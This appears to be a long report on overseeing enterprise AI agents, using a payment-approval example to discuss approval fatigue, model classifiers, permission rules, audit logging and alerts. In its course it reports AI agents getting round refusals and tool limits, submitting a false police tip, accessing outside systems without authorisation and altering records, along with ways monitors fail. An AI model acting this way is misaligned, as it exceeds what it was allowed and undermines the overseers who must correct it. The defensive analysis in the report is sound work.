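| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
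|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt with a short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs of the action as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log in order of time | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

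For the auditor's file, the consequence summary would show that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The user's exact restriction, "summary totals only", would appear above the summary. The summary would not label the action a violation, so the reviewer would still have to compare the action with the restriction. Each statement in the summary would link to the recorded events that support it.

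Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the information. The further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a drop of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the summary did no better than the log, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 for each. But reviewers with the summary were somewhat faster, so an integrator who already has the full log loses little by organising it this way.

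A good summary can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants used the standard display, a long list of steps with summaries in between, and missed small errors that mattered. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

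For the last study, the researchers built a new interface that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each to the evidence. Participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. They were right in 72.9% of cases with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When they found an error, it took them 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

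With 12 participants, these differences are imprecise, but the mechanism is plausible. The marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met got a green tick. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

If the accounts-payable agent marks its own request "invoice matches purchase order", the clerk has another reason to approve it but no additional evidence. The mark is useful if ordinary software, rather than the agent, has compared the two records. For the same reason, Hossain and colleagues build their summaries from a recorder that the agent cannot write to. They did not test what reviewers do when a summary is wrong, which they name as a necessary next study.

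### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose that 1% of the manufacturer's 200 daily requests are harmful, for example because the amount is wrong or the account belongs to a fraudster. The clerk then receives two harmful requests and 198 sound ones. If u is the share of unsafe requests that reviewers approve and s the share of sound ones, then each day

harmful payments passed = 200 × 0.01 × u

sound payments refused = 200 × 0.99 × (1 − s)

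The table applies the study's rates. The last column multiplies the median time by 200. This probably understates the work, because a few difficult requests can take far longer than the median.

| Interface | Harmful payments passed per day | Sound payments refused per day | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 1.10 | 16.5 | 54 minutes |
| Exact inputs | 0.87 | 19.8 | 78 minutes |
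| Full log | 0.65 | 24.8 | 129 minutes |
| Consequence summary | 0.48 | 28.1 | 111 minutes |

Over 250 working days, about 275 harmful payments would get through with the conventional prompt and 121 with the consequence summary. The summary is a large improvement, but 121 is still a bad result for a control that takes someone nearly two hours a day.

Compared with the conventional prompt, the summary stops about 0.6 more harmful payments a day but also holds up nearly 12 more sound ones, or roughly 19 for each additional harmful payment stopped. Avoiding an €8,400 loss justifies those delays if a refusal only means that a colleague takes a second look, but it may not if a supplier stops delivering brackets. Under either interface, only about one refusal in 20 would be correct, and a clerk who later learns this will probably refuse less often.

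The main problem with applying the study's rates to the clerk is that half the study's requests were harmful, which gave participants good reason to stay suspicious. Only one in a hundred of the clerk's requests would be harmful, so the clerk would probably approve more of everything. The table is therefore likely to understate how many harmful payments pass and overstate how many sound ones the clerk refuses. Claude Code's users, whose requests are real and mostly harmless, refuse 3% of prompts, which would be six a day for the manufacturer. If the clerk caught harmful payments only as often as Anthropic's testers caught planted commands, an average of 1.7 of the two harmful payments would pass each day, or 1.9 at the rate testers reached after 50 prompts.

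Nobody has measured these rates for a payment queue. A client could measure them by occasionally inserting a test payment that the clerk should refuse and that other software will block even if the clerk approves it. The share of test payments the clerk catches would be more informative than the approval rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time, rotating them between tasks, and assigning reviews to people with the expertise to judge the agent's output. Falling disagreement could mean that reviewers have become less careful or that the agent has improved, and the test payments would help show which.

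### Asking about fewer actions

If too many prompts cause approval fatigue, one remedy is to ask only about actions that can't be undone. Such actions may be rare. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a secondary account of Anthropic's research on agent use, reports that 0.8% of agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask about eight of every 1,000 actions.

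However, the manufacturer already roughly follows this rule, since its agent asks for approval only for payments. Each invoice takes three calls, so the agent makes about 600 calls and asks for approval on 200 of them. The rule saves many prompts for a coding agent, which mostly reads and edits files, but far fewer for an agent whose whole job is to do something irreversible.

Someone can cancel a payment until the evening's bank run, so the integrator could classify payments as reversible, but this protects the company only if someone looks at them before then. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by impact as well as reversibility. Software blocks the dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. For payments, impact is the more useful measure, because paying a €40 invoice is as irreversible as paying one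 for €84,000.

Asking less often can in principle make a system safer, as Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues with a simulation. In the model, a reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests judges the next one correctly with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Turan modeled a reviewer who judges the first C requests perfectly, then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. A language model scored the risk of 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and Turan varied how many went to the reviewer. With C at 50, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw all 125, but only 22% did when the reviewer saw just the riskiest 72%, because the reviewer was less tired when judging the riskier actions.

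For a clerk with the same capacity and no chance to recover during the day, reliability would fall to its minimum of 20% at request 90. If harmful payments were spread evenly over the 200 requests, the clerk would approve slightly more than half of the harmful ones. Turan also simulates an attacker who floods a reviewer with harmless requests to get a malicious one approved. A dishonest supplier could do the same with many tiny invoices.

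Turan acknowledges that all of these results follow from the assumed formula, and no human data went into it. The idea that tired reviewers miss more is sound and fits the drop in Anthropic's test. But Turan's curve can't be used to determine the right number of requests, because we don't know how quickly a finance clerk tires or whether a break resets the count.

### Rules written in advance

A person could also write a permission policy once, before the agent starts, instead of approving each action. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody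 had asked for.

Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, participants approved every action. In the second, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the participant. In the third, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| Arrangement | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach prompts approved | Total time |
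|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120 s |
| Rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% | 129 s |

The rules protected people least. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, they were still significantly worse than approving every action, but not significantly worse than the model's review. Participants mostly put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to answer prompts during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under the rules, participants had approved 133 when prompted. Participants who used rules felt no less in control than the others did.

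Participants probably approved some overreach actions, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, simply because they wanted them. Yan counts anything outside the assigned task as overreach, however mild, and all 31 people who saw the request to phone the airport approved it. But participants had also said beforehand what they would allow, and when the agent asked, they approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions of a kind to which they had answered "never".

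It isn't clear why people with rules approved more readily than people who saw every action. Those with rules may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases. They also saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, so the two groups' approval rates are not quite comparable. The study covered 18 actions in a few minutes, with no real money at stake, so it is weak evidence of how a clerk would review actions months into the job.

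The lesson for integrators is that a rule helps only if it decides in advance whether the agent may act. "Ask about spending" leaves each decision to the user. In the simulated day, every action in the private-data category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of them without blocking anything legitimate. However, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for that category.

The manufacturer is in a better position to write decisive rules than someone planning a trip, because its payments are so regular. Suppose a rule pays an invoice automatically if it matches its order, stays below €2,000 and goes to an account that has not changed for a year, and that this covers 170 of the 200 requests. The clerk then has 16 minutes for each of the other 30. But some harmful payments will also satisfy the rule, such as an invoice for goods that never arrived. If q is the share that does, and v is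 the share of the remaining harmful requests that the clerk approves, the total share passed is

q + (1 − q) × v

With a consequence summary for all 200 requests, the share of harmful payments approved was 24.2%. If the rule approves 10% of harmful payments, the clerk has to approve less than 16% of the rest to improve on that figure. This seems achievable with a sixth as many requests to review, but it depends on the clerk's attention, which the integrator can check with test payments. Some limits need no reviewer, such as a payment ceiling that the payment system enforces.

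Software might also learn the rules from a person's past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an assistant should share in various situations. They built a model that predicted the answers with 85.1% accuracy overall and 94.4% accuracy on high-confidence predictions. They also found that participants often granted too much or too little, so even a correct prediction of someone's answer may be the wrong permission. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system trained on such approvals would learn to approve requests too readily.

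### A second model as reviewer

Vendors have mostly replaced the human approver with another model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent approval prompts and a model reviewer they could hardly inspect or control.

In Anthropic's version, auto mode, actions that cannot change anything and edits inside the project folder run without review. A classifier, a model that decides whether an action may run, reviews the rest. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the tool outputs, which may contain injected instructions. When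 the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

In March, Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | Quick decision only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
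| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

Without the second look, the tool would block one in 12 harmless actions, which would interrupt work too often for it to be usable. But the second look also lets more of the harmful actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, it detected that the agent was about to overwrite shared code but treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

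At these rates, a model reviewer would approve 0.34 of the manufacturer's two harmful payments a day and refuse 0.8 of its 198 sound ones. Both figures are better than those for any interface in the study by Hossain and colleagues, but the rates are much worse on harder tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. Some of the actions that exceeded permission never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of those that did. At the overall rates from this test, the model would approve 1.6 harmful payments and refuse 39 sound ones each day.

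Both results can be right, because the tests measured different things. The independent test varied how specific the request was, so the classifier often had to guess what the user had authorised. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, and auto mode blocked 89% of them, while the testers had caught 13.6%. Nobody seems to have tested people on the ambiguous scenarios, so it's unknown whether they would do better than the classifier.

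Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since March. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after changes to the classifier. In another outside evaluation, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This last comparison is the weakest because users chose the mode themselves, presumably for different work.

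OpenAI offers a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. OpenAI found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that employees had approved themselves. Daniel Vaughan's *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) reports that it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in OpenAI's tests, which used largely synthetic cases. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature decides only on requests that a person would otherwise have had to approve, and the agent's other limits stay the same.

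None of these rates comes from finance, where auto mode's classifier would miss some errors because it doesn't see tool outputs. The accounts-payable agent learns the contents of invoices and purchase orders from those outputs. To the classifier, a payment of €84,000 for an €8,400 invoice would look like an ordinary tool call in line with the finance manager's standing instruction. An integrator could let the classifier read the invoice, but then a supplier's text could influence the classifier as well as the agent. It would be safer to have ordinary software extract the amounts and account numbers and pass only those to the classifier.

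Hossain and colleagues suggest using an automated monitor to sort agents' requests and sending a human reviewer the cases where it lacks the evidence to decide, with the gap clearly marked. The monitor traces where data came from without using a language model. It reduced harmful runs from 52 of 120 to six with one agent and from 58 to seven with another, but it also blocked a few legitimate tasks.

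In Yan's study, the model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, who still approved 46.1% of them. Having fewer prompts didn't make them stricter than the people who were asked to approve every action, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. If the clerk sees only another "Approve payment?" prompt, much of the benefit of the model's check is lost, so the request should at least state what the model found wrong. Some actions can stay blocked without anyone being asked to approve them. Auto mode has a category of such actions, which includes sending secrets outside the company, and a user who wants one anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

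An agent can also keep pursuing a goal after a person refuses its requests. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Both Anthropic and OpenAI tell a blocked agent to look for a safer way, which is useful when the person objected only to the method. But if the clerk refuses a payment because the supplier looks fraudulent, the agent should not try again with two smaller payments. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

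Many integrators will have a model reviewing their agents' actions without having chosen one. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, where a model reviews actions, while agents built with Anthropic's developer kit still started with manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is reasonable for people who read each request carefully, and in March Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for such users. But its own test suggests that few people review that way for long, so a client that follows the advice, or has a legal duty to keep a person in charge, still has to keep that person's queue short enough for careful review.

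## Logging and the detection of harm

Once a harmful action has got past the clerk or the model reviewer, the client needs its audit log to work out what happened. The log can also reveal the harm in time to undo it, but only if a person or a program is monitoring the log. In two cases at Anthropic in 2026, the company had records of the incident but didn't find it until months later.

### What a record has to hold

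Suppose the bracket supplier phones on Thursday to say that it never received its €8,400. The money was sent on Monday to an account that isn't the supplier's. The wrong account number may have come from a forged invoice or an altered purchase order, or the model may have miscopied it. Each cause needs a different fix. The table compares a record that would identify the cause with one that a shared finance account might leave.

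| | Sound record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Finance manager's standing instruction, version 3; trigger: an e-mail to the supplier mailbox | None |
| Acting for | Finance manager | None |
| Agent | Accounts-payable agent, own account; versions of the model, prompt and tool list | Shared finance account |
| Had read | E-mail and invoice (account ending 0417); purchase order (account ending 2291) | None |
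| Tool call | Create payment: bracket supplier, €8,400, account ending 0417 | "Payment created" |
| Approval | Named clerk, 14:06; screen showed supplier, amount and account; clerk did not open the invoice | None |
| Effect | Payment created at 14:07, sent in the 18:00 bank run, accepted by the bank | €8,400, Monday, 14:07 |

The poor record is accurate, but the manufacturer can't tell from it which program made the payment, because several log in with the same account. An investigator can use the sound record to see within minutes that the bank account number came from the invoice and differed from the one on the purchase order. The agent had compared the goods and the price, which matched. The clerk saw an account number but had nothing to compare it with. The obvious fix is for ordinary software to compare the two account numbers before the request reaches the clerk.

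The text an agent read is probably the easiest log entry to leave out, since conventional programs rarely need it. A conventional payment program does the same thing with the same inputs, so an engineer can often work out what it did from its code. A language model may act differently on the same text, and a supplier's e-mail can change what it does. Running the agent again later wouldn't prove what it did the first time, particularly if the vendor had replaced the model in between, so the log also needs version numbers.

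The inputs of a call don't always reveal its effect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A log with only the requested address would contain the short link but not the site behind it. For payments, the payment system should log the effect, because the agent's program may record only that it sent a request. The log should also include refused calls. An agent that is refused three times when it tries to read salaries has done no harm yet, but somebody should find out why it tried.

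### The agent's own account

Agents usually end a run with a summary, such as "Invoice matched and payment prepared", which is much easier to read than a log. The model writes this summary from the text in its context and has no separate record of what it did or why. If a tool reported success too early, the summary will repeat the mistake, and a forged invoice that influenced the payment can also influence the summary. Summaries can also omit the harm entirely. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, this happened in more than half of Gemini 3.5 Flash's harmful sessions.

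An agent's later explanation, like the "confession" Crane obtained after the PocketOS deletion, may help an investigator find the right log entry, but the entry is the evidence.

An agent's summary is useful when software compares it with the record. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing a system's reports to its operators with its actions. If the accounts-payable agent reports that an invoice matched its order, but the log contains no lookup of that order, somebody should hold the payment. The paper draws on 14 expert interviews, and it acknowledges that nobody has validated its detection frameworks against real incidents. This comparison needs little validation, though, because software can check directly whether the log contains the lookup.

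### Gaps in products that already keep logs

Even a large vendor's product can fail to log access to files. When Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises a file for a user, the client's audit log should contain an entry for the access. In July 2025, Zack Korman, whom heise online's article *AI assistant* credits with the discovery, noticed that the entry was sometimes missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, written by Korman, explains that the entry depended on how Copilot presented its answer, although the file access was the same. A dishonest employee could have used this to read files without leaving a record. Entries could also go missing by accident, as Korman found while trying to generate log entries to test a product at his company, Pistachio.

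Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would go out on 17 August 2025. It did not issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a known flaw, because customers had nothing to install. On 14 August it said it had no plans to disclose the problem. According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury of Zenity had found and disclosed the same flaw a year earlier.

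The fix could not restore entries that Copilot had never written, so a customer investigating a leak from the spring of 2025 can't treat a missing Copilot entry as proof that nobody read the file through Copilot. Microsoft's reason for issuing no CVE makes sense for the software, which it updated itself, but customers still had to stop relying on part of their old logs.

Even when logging works, an investigator who searches only for file accesses will miss everything that people read through Copilot. The log records Copilot's accesses separately, as Copilot interactions. Pistachio considers this correct, since the user didn't open the file directly.

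The second Microsoft product with a documented gap is Copilot Studio, and there the missing entries concerned changes to the agents themselves. The researchers behind Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) created an agent in August 2025, changed settings whose changes Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours and searched the log. They found no entries for four kinds of change:

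- whether users must sign in to the agent
- whether the agent's conversations go to a monitoring service
- who inside the company may use the agent
- publication of a new version

Someone with permission to edit an agent could have made it public and turned off the recording of its conversations, and the log would have contained neither change. Microsoft's separate log of Copilot interactions would not have helped, because it covers only signed-in users. That limit is part of how the product works, so a client with a public agent needs another record of what the agent tells people.

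Microsoft fixed all four by 5 October 2025, and Datadog confirmed it. But in November, Datadog found that the entries for sign-in and conversation recording were missing again. Microsoft prepared another fix for January, and one of the two entries then appeared some of the time. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem, and as of 10 March Datadog still could not get either entry reliably. For a fifth kind of event, Microsoft decided that the log was right and changed the documentation.

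Datadog sells log monitoring, so it benefits when customers worry about their logs, but its test is easy to repeat. An integrator can perform each important action once, wait a day and look for its log entry. The client should repeat the test every few months, because a gap that Microsoft closed in October had partly reopened by November.

### Joining the records

No single system at the manufacturer holds everything a sound record needs. The agent's program holds what the model read and proposed, the approval queue holds the clerk's decision, and the payment system holds the result. If each keeps its own log, an investigator has to match entries by time, which becomes guesswork when 200 payments go through in a day.

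Tracing solves this by giving every run an identifier that each system copies into its log entries. In OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard, the record of a whole run is called a trace and each step is called a span. A span has a name, a start and end time, and the identifier of the step that caused it. In the bracket run, the spans would cover the model's calls, the reading of the e-mail, the order lookup, the wait for approval and the payment. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI also include common names for items such as the agent, the model and the tool, so a client can search logs from different vendors in the same way.

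Engineers developed tracing mainly to find slow or broken steps, and its usual settings suit that purpose. OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording message contents and tool call inputs optional because they can be sensitive. An integrator who keeps the defaults may get a trace showing that a payment tool ran for 0.8 seconds, but not the amount or the account. Many systems also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If a company keeps one trace in ten, there is a 90% chance that it has no trace of a given payment. The integrator should exempt payments from sampling, and record who approved each payment and whom the agent acted for if the product doesn't already do so.

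### Keeping the agent out of the log

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake, even without intending to. The patching agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario deleted firewall logs because someone asked it to and its permissions allowed it. Anthropic has also published case studies of misaligned agents, including one that altered records and one that mislabelled a transcript. These examples don't show that concealment is common. In four incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, though this is a developer's assessment of its own model. A simple precaution is to let the agent's program add log entries but not change or delete them, and to have a different administrator control the log.

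A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each record r gets a hash h, which software computes from the record and the hash before it:

h₁ = H(r₁), and then hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

If somebody changes record 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all of them, so the client should store the latest hash somewhere else each day, for example with its auditor. The chain also can't reveal that an entry was never written, so a log affected by the Copilot flaw could still have had an intact chain.

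To find missing entries, the client has to compare the log with an independent record. The manufacturer can check the bank's list of outgoing payments against the log every evening. A payment with no log entry means that the log has a gap or that somebody found another way to pay, and either is worth investigating. This check is harder for an agent that only reads files, because reading a file doesn't create an independent record the way a payment does.

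### What it costs to keep

Storing logs is cheap for an agent like the manufacturer's. Its 600 calls a day, at an assumed five kilobytes each, produce three megabytes, or about 750 megabytes over 250 working days. Copies of 200 invoices a day, at 200 kilobytes each, would add ten gigabytes a year. The manufacturer therefore has no reason to delete records to save money. An agent that works all day in a browser, with a screenshot saved at every step, can produce far more data.

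Privacy is the better argument for keeping less data. A full log is a second copy of the suppliers' e-mails and bank details, and often a less protected one. It may also contain access tokens if the integrator doesn't remove them before storage. It also records how long the clerk looked at each payment, which helps show whether approval works, but the clerk may reasonably object if a manager uses it to rate staff.

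The manufacturer could keep two records. The smaller one would hold the identifiers, amounts, approvals and a hash of each document, and would be kept for years. The other would hold the full text of what the agent read. Only a few people could open it, and it would expire sooner. As long as the mailbox still has an invoice, the hash could later prove whether it is the one the agent read.

Clients still have to keep the full text for longer than it takes to notice a problem. Anthropic took 72 days to find one of the incidents below and about seven months to find another. In the same position, a client that kept full text for 30 days would know that its agent had sent something but not what had led to it.

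### Records that nobody had looked at

On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the website described no perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account.

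Anthropic did not discover this until 28 September. It told the police on 7 October according to the department, or on 8 October according to Anthropic. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their own records, labelled as spam and never forwarded to them. Both sides therefore had a record of the action, but nobody had acted on either one. The police could hardly have recognised the sender, because the model had left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic was much better placed to notice, because it knew which model was running and what its task was.

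Anthropic described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair for a tip that went into a spam folder, but Anthropic was lucky that it did. Anthropic would have taken just as long to notice a more convincing tip, and detectives would have been working on it in the meantime.

An earlier search at Anthropic missed an incident because it left out some relevant transcripts. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have got online. To save time,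 it had used an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January.

Reading the 141,000 more carefully would not have helped, because the mistake was in choosing what to scan. Logging the network access each run actually had, rather than the access it was supposed to have, might have helped. For an enterprise agent, the equivalent is to record whether a run used the production database, regardless of what the configuration file was meant to specify.

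Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. A person spending two minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 150 working years, so using a model was the only realistic option. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding those four again is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The scan was also looking for break-ins, so it wasn't designed to catch a false statement in a public form. Anthropic found the police tip nearly three weeks after it published these results.

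OpenAI had a larger problem of the same kind. In July it disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) report in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that two months later the company was still trying to establish everything its agents had done. On 25 September OpenAI announced that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, but it declined to say when the leak happened. By 1 October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which quotes Reuters. Smalley (2026) writes in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that outside investigators who had begun only days earlier reported finding agents' activity on 55 websites.

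Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI lacked records or had too many to search quickly. Either way, an organisation that has to warn others must be able to search its logs by the system or person affected. If the manufacturer learns of the forged invoice on Thursday, it should be able to list every payment in the past six months that went to an account other than the one on the order. Many companies would probably struggle to do this, since almost half of those in the EMA survey could not easily produce one agent's record for 30 days.

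### Alerts that come in time

An alert prevents harm only if someone can still act on it. Let d be the time from the action to the alert, r the time a person needs to respond, and w the time during which the action can still be undone. The alert is early enough if

d + r < w

The bracket payment entered the system at 14:07 and went out with the 18:00 payment run, so w was three hours and 53 minutes. A report that finance reads on Tuesday morning comes too late to stop the payment. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives its customers more time, but the delay can run out over a weekend.

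For the police tip, w was practically zero, since Anthropic could not take the form back. Software has to stop such an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this in its test environments. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also built tools that, when tested, blocked every case in its October report. Because the tools were built with those cases in mind, the result is only weak evidence that they would block an unfamiliar one. Anthropic seems to agree, because it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable.

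The manufacturer can start with simpler alerts, because it knows what a normal payment looks like. Ordinary software can flag an account number that differs from the one on the order, a second payment for the same invoice, or a call the payment system refused. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed also favoured watching for agents that do far more than their task requires. If a clerk asks about one supplier and the agent reads the orders of 60, it may have misunderstood or may be following someone else's instructions. Continuous activity at a pace no human could sustain turned out to be a poor signal, because it is easy to imitate and is normal for an agent that works overnight.

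Too many alerts cause the same problem as the approval queue. If the manufacturer's rules flagged 1.9%, the same share as Anthropic's first stage, the agent's 600 daily calls would produce about 11 alerts, which one person can review properly. With ten times as many, each would probably get as little attention as the clerk's 199th payment. The client can check whether someone is reviewing the alerts by sending an occasional harmless test alert and measuring the response time.

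That person needs the authority to cancel a payment and disable the agent's account without first finding a manager. During the rollout, alerts often go to the integrator, who set them up and knows what they mean. Unless someone changes the alert address before the integrator leaves, the next alert at 14:07 will go to a mailbox that nobody at the manufacturer reads.

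## Responsibility among vendors, integrators and clients

When an alert goes to an integrator who has already left, neither the integrator nor the manufacturer has clearly broken a promise. The integrator delivered a working alert, and the manufacturer assumed somebody was receiving it. Such gaps arise easily because up to four parties control an agent's settings. One company makes the model. Another runs the platform, the software that hosts the agent or holds the data, such as Salesforce or Railway. The integrator connects the two, and the client decides who may use the result.

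Cloud companies call a similar division "shared responsibility", under which the provider secures the service and the customer secures what it does with the service. With an agent, each party has up to three others who might already have checked a setting.

| Party | What it controls | What it may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model's behaviour, which versions are on offer and for how long | Somebody has limited what the agent can reach |
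| Platform | Which scopes exist, what a deletion does, what the log records, the defaults | Customers read the documentation and change unsuitable defaults |
| Integrator | Tools, tokens, triggers, approval steps, alerts | The platform's log is complete, and the client knows who has which rights |
| Client | Staff accounts, who approves, which outside tools staff may connect, when to go live | The integrator has tested the controls |

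After the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab pointed to the token Crane created, and Crane pointed to Railway's API and Cursor. Each was largely right about the other's settings. ServiceNow left it to customers to change the settings that had let its agents leak a restricted ticket.

The bracket payment that went to the wrong account could lead to the same argument. The model copied the account number correctly from a forged invoice, and the payment system received a valid token and a well-formed request. The integrator built the comparison of goods and price that the finance manager had asked for, and may have assumed that the payment system compared account numbers. The clerk may have assumed that the agent did. To prevent this, the manufacturer could keep a list of checks, each with the name of one person who has tested it and the date of the test. The list helps only with checks that somebody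 thought of, and an experienced integrator will probably think of more than a client using its first agent.

Some companies now fill several of these roles. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* (2026) reports that four technology companies committed roughly $9 billion between May and July 2026 to putting engineers inside their customers' organisations. Besides OpenAI's Deployment Company, the total includes $2.5 billion from Microsoft, $1 billion from AWS and a $1.5 billion venture between Anthropic and several investment firms. A client that buys the model and the integration from one company has only that company to contact about problems. But the company's engineers have little reason to look for faults in their employer's product, and it was an outside company, Datadog, that reported the gaps in Copilot Studio's log.

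### One supplier's tokens, hundreds of clients

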